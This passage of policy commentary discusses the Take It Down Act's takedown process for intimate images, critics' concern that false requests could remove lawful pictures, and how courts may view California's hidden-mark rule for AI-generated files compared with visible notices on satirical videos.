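Intimate images are easier to regulate, because they harm a particular person's privacy and add little to public debate. But critics of the Take It Down Act, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object to its removal process. A platform has 48 hours to judge a request and can be penalized for wrongly leaving an image up but not for wrongly removing one. Someone could therefore use a false request to get a lawful picture removed. A penalty for knowingly false requests would reduce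 this problem without delaying help for victims.

Courts are more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their products. California's requirement for hidden marks may fall into this category, since the marks record that an AI system generated a file and don't interrupt what the viewer sees. A law requiring a notice across a satirist's video is much harder to defend, even if the notice is accurate.
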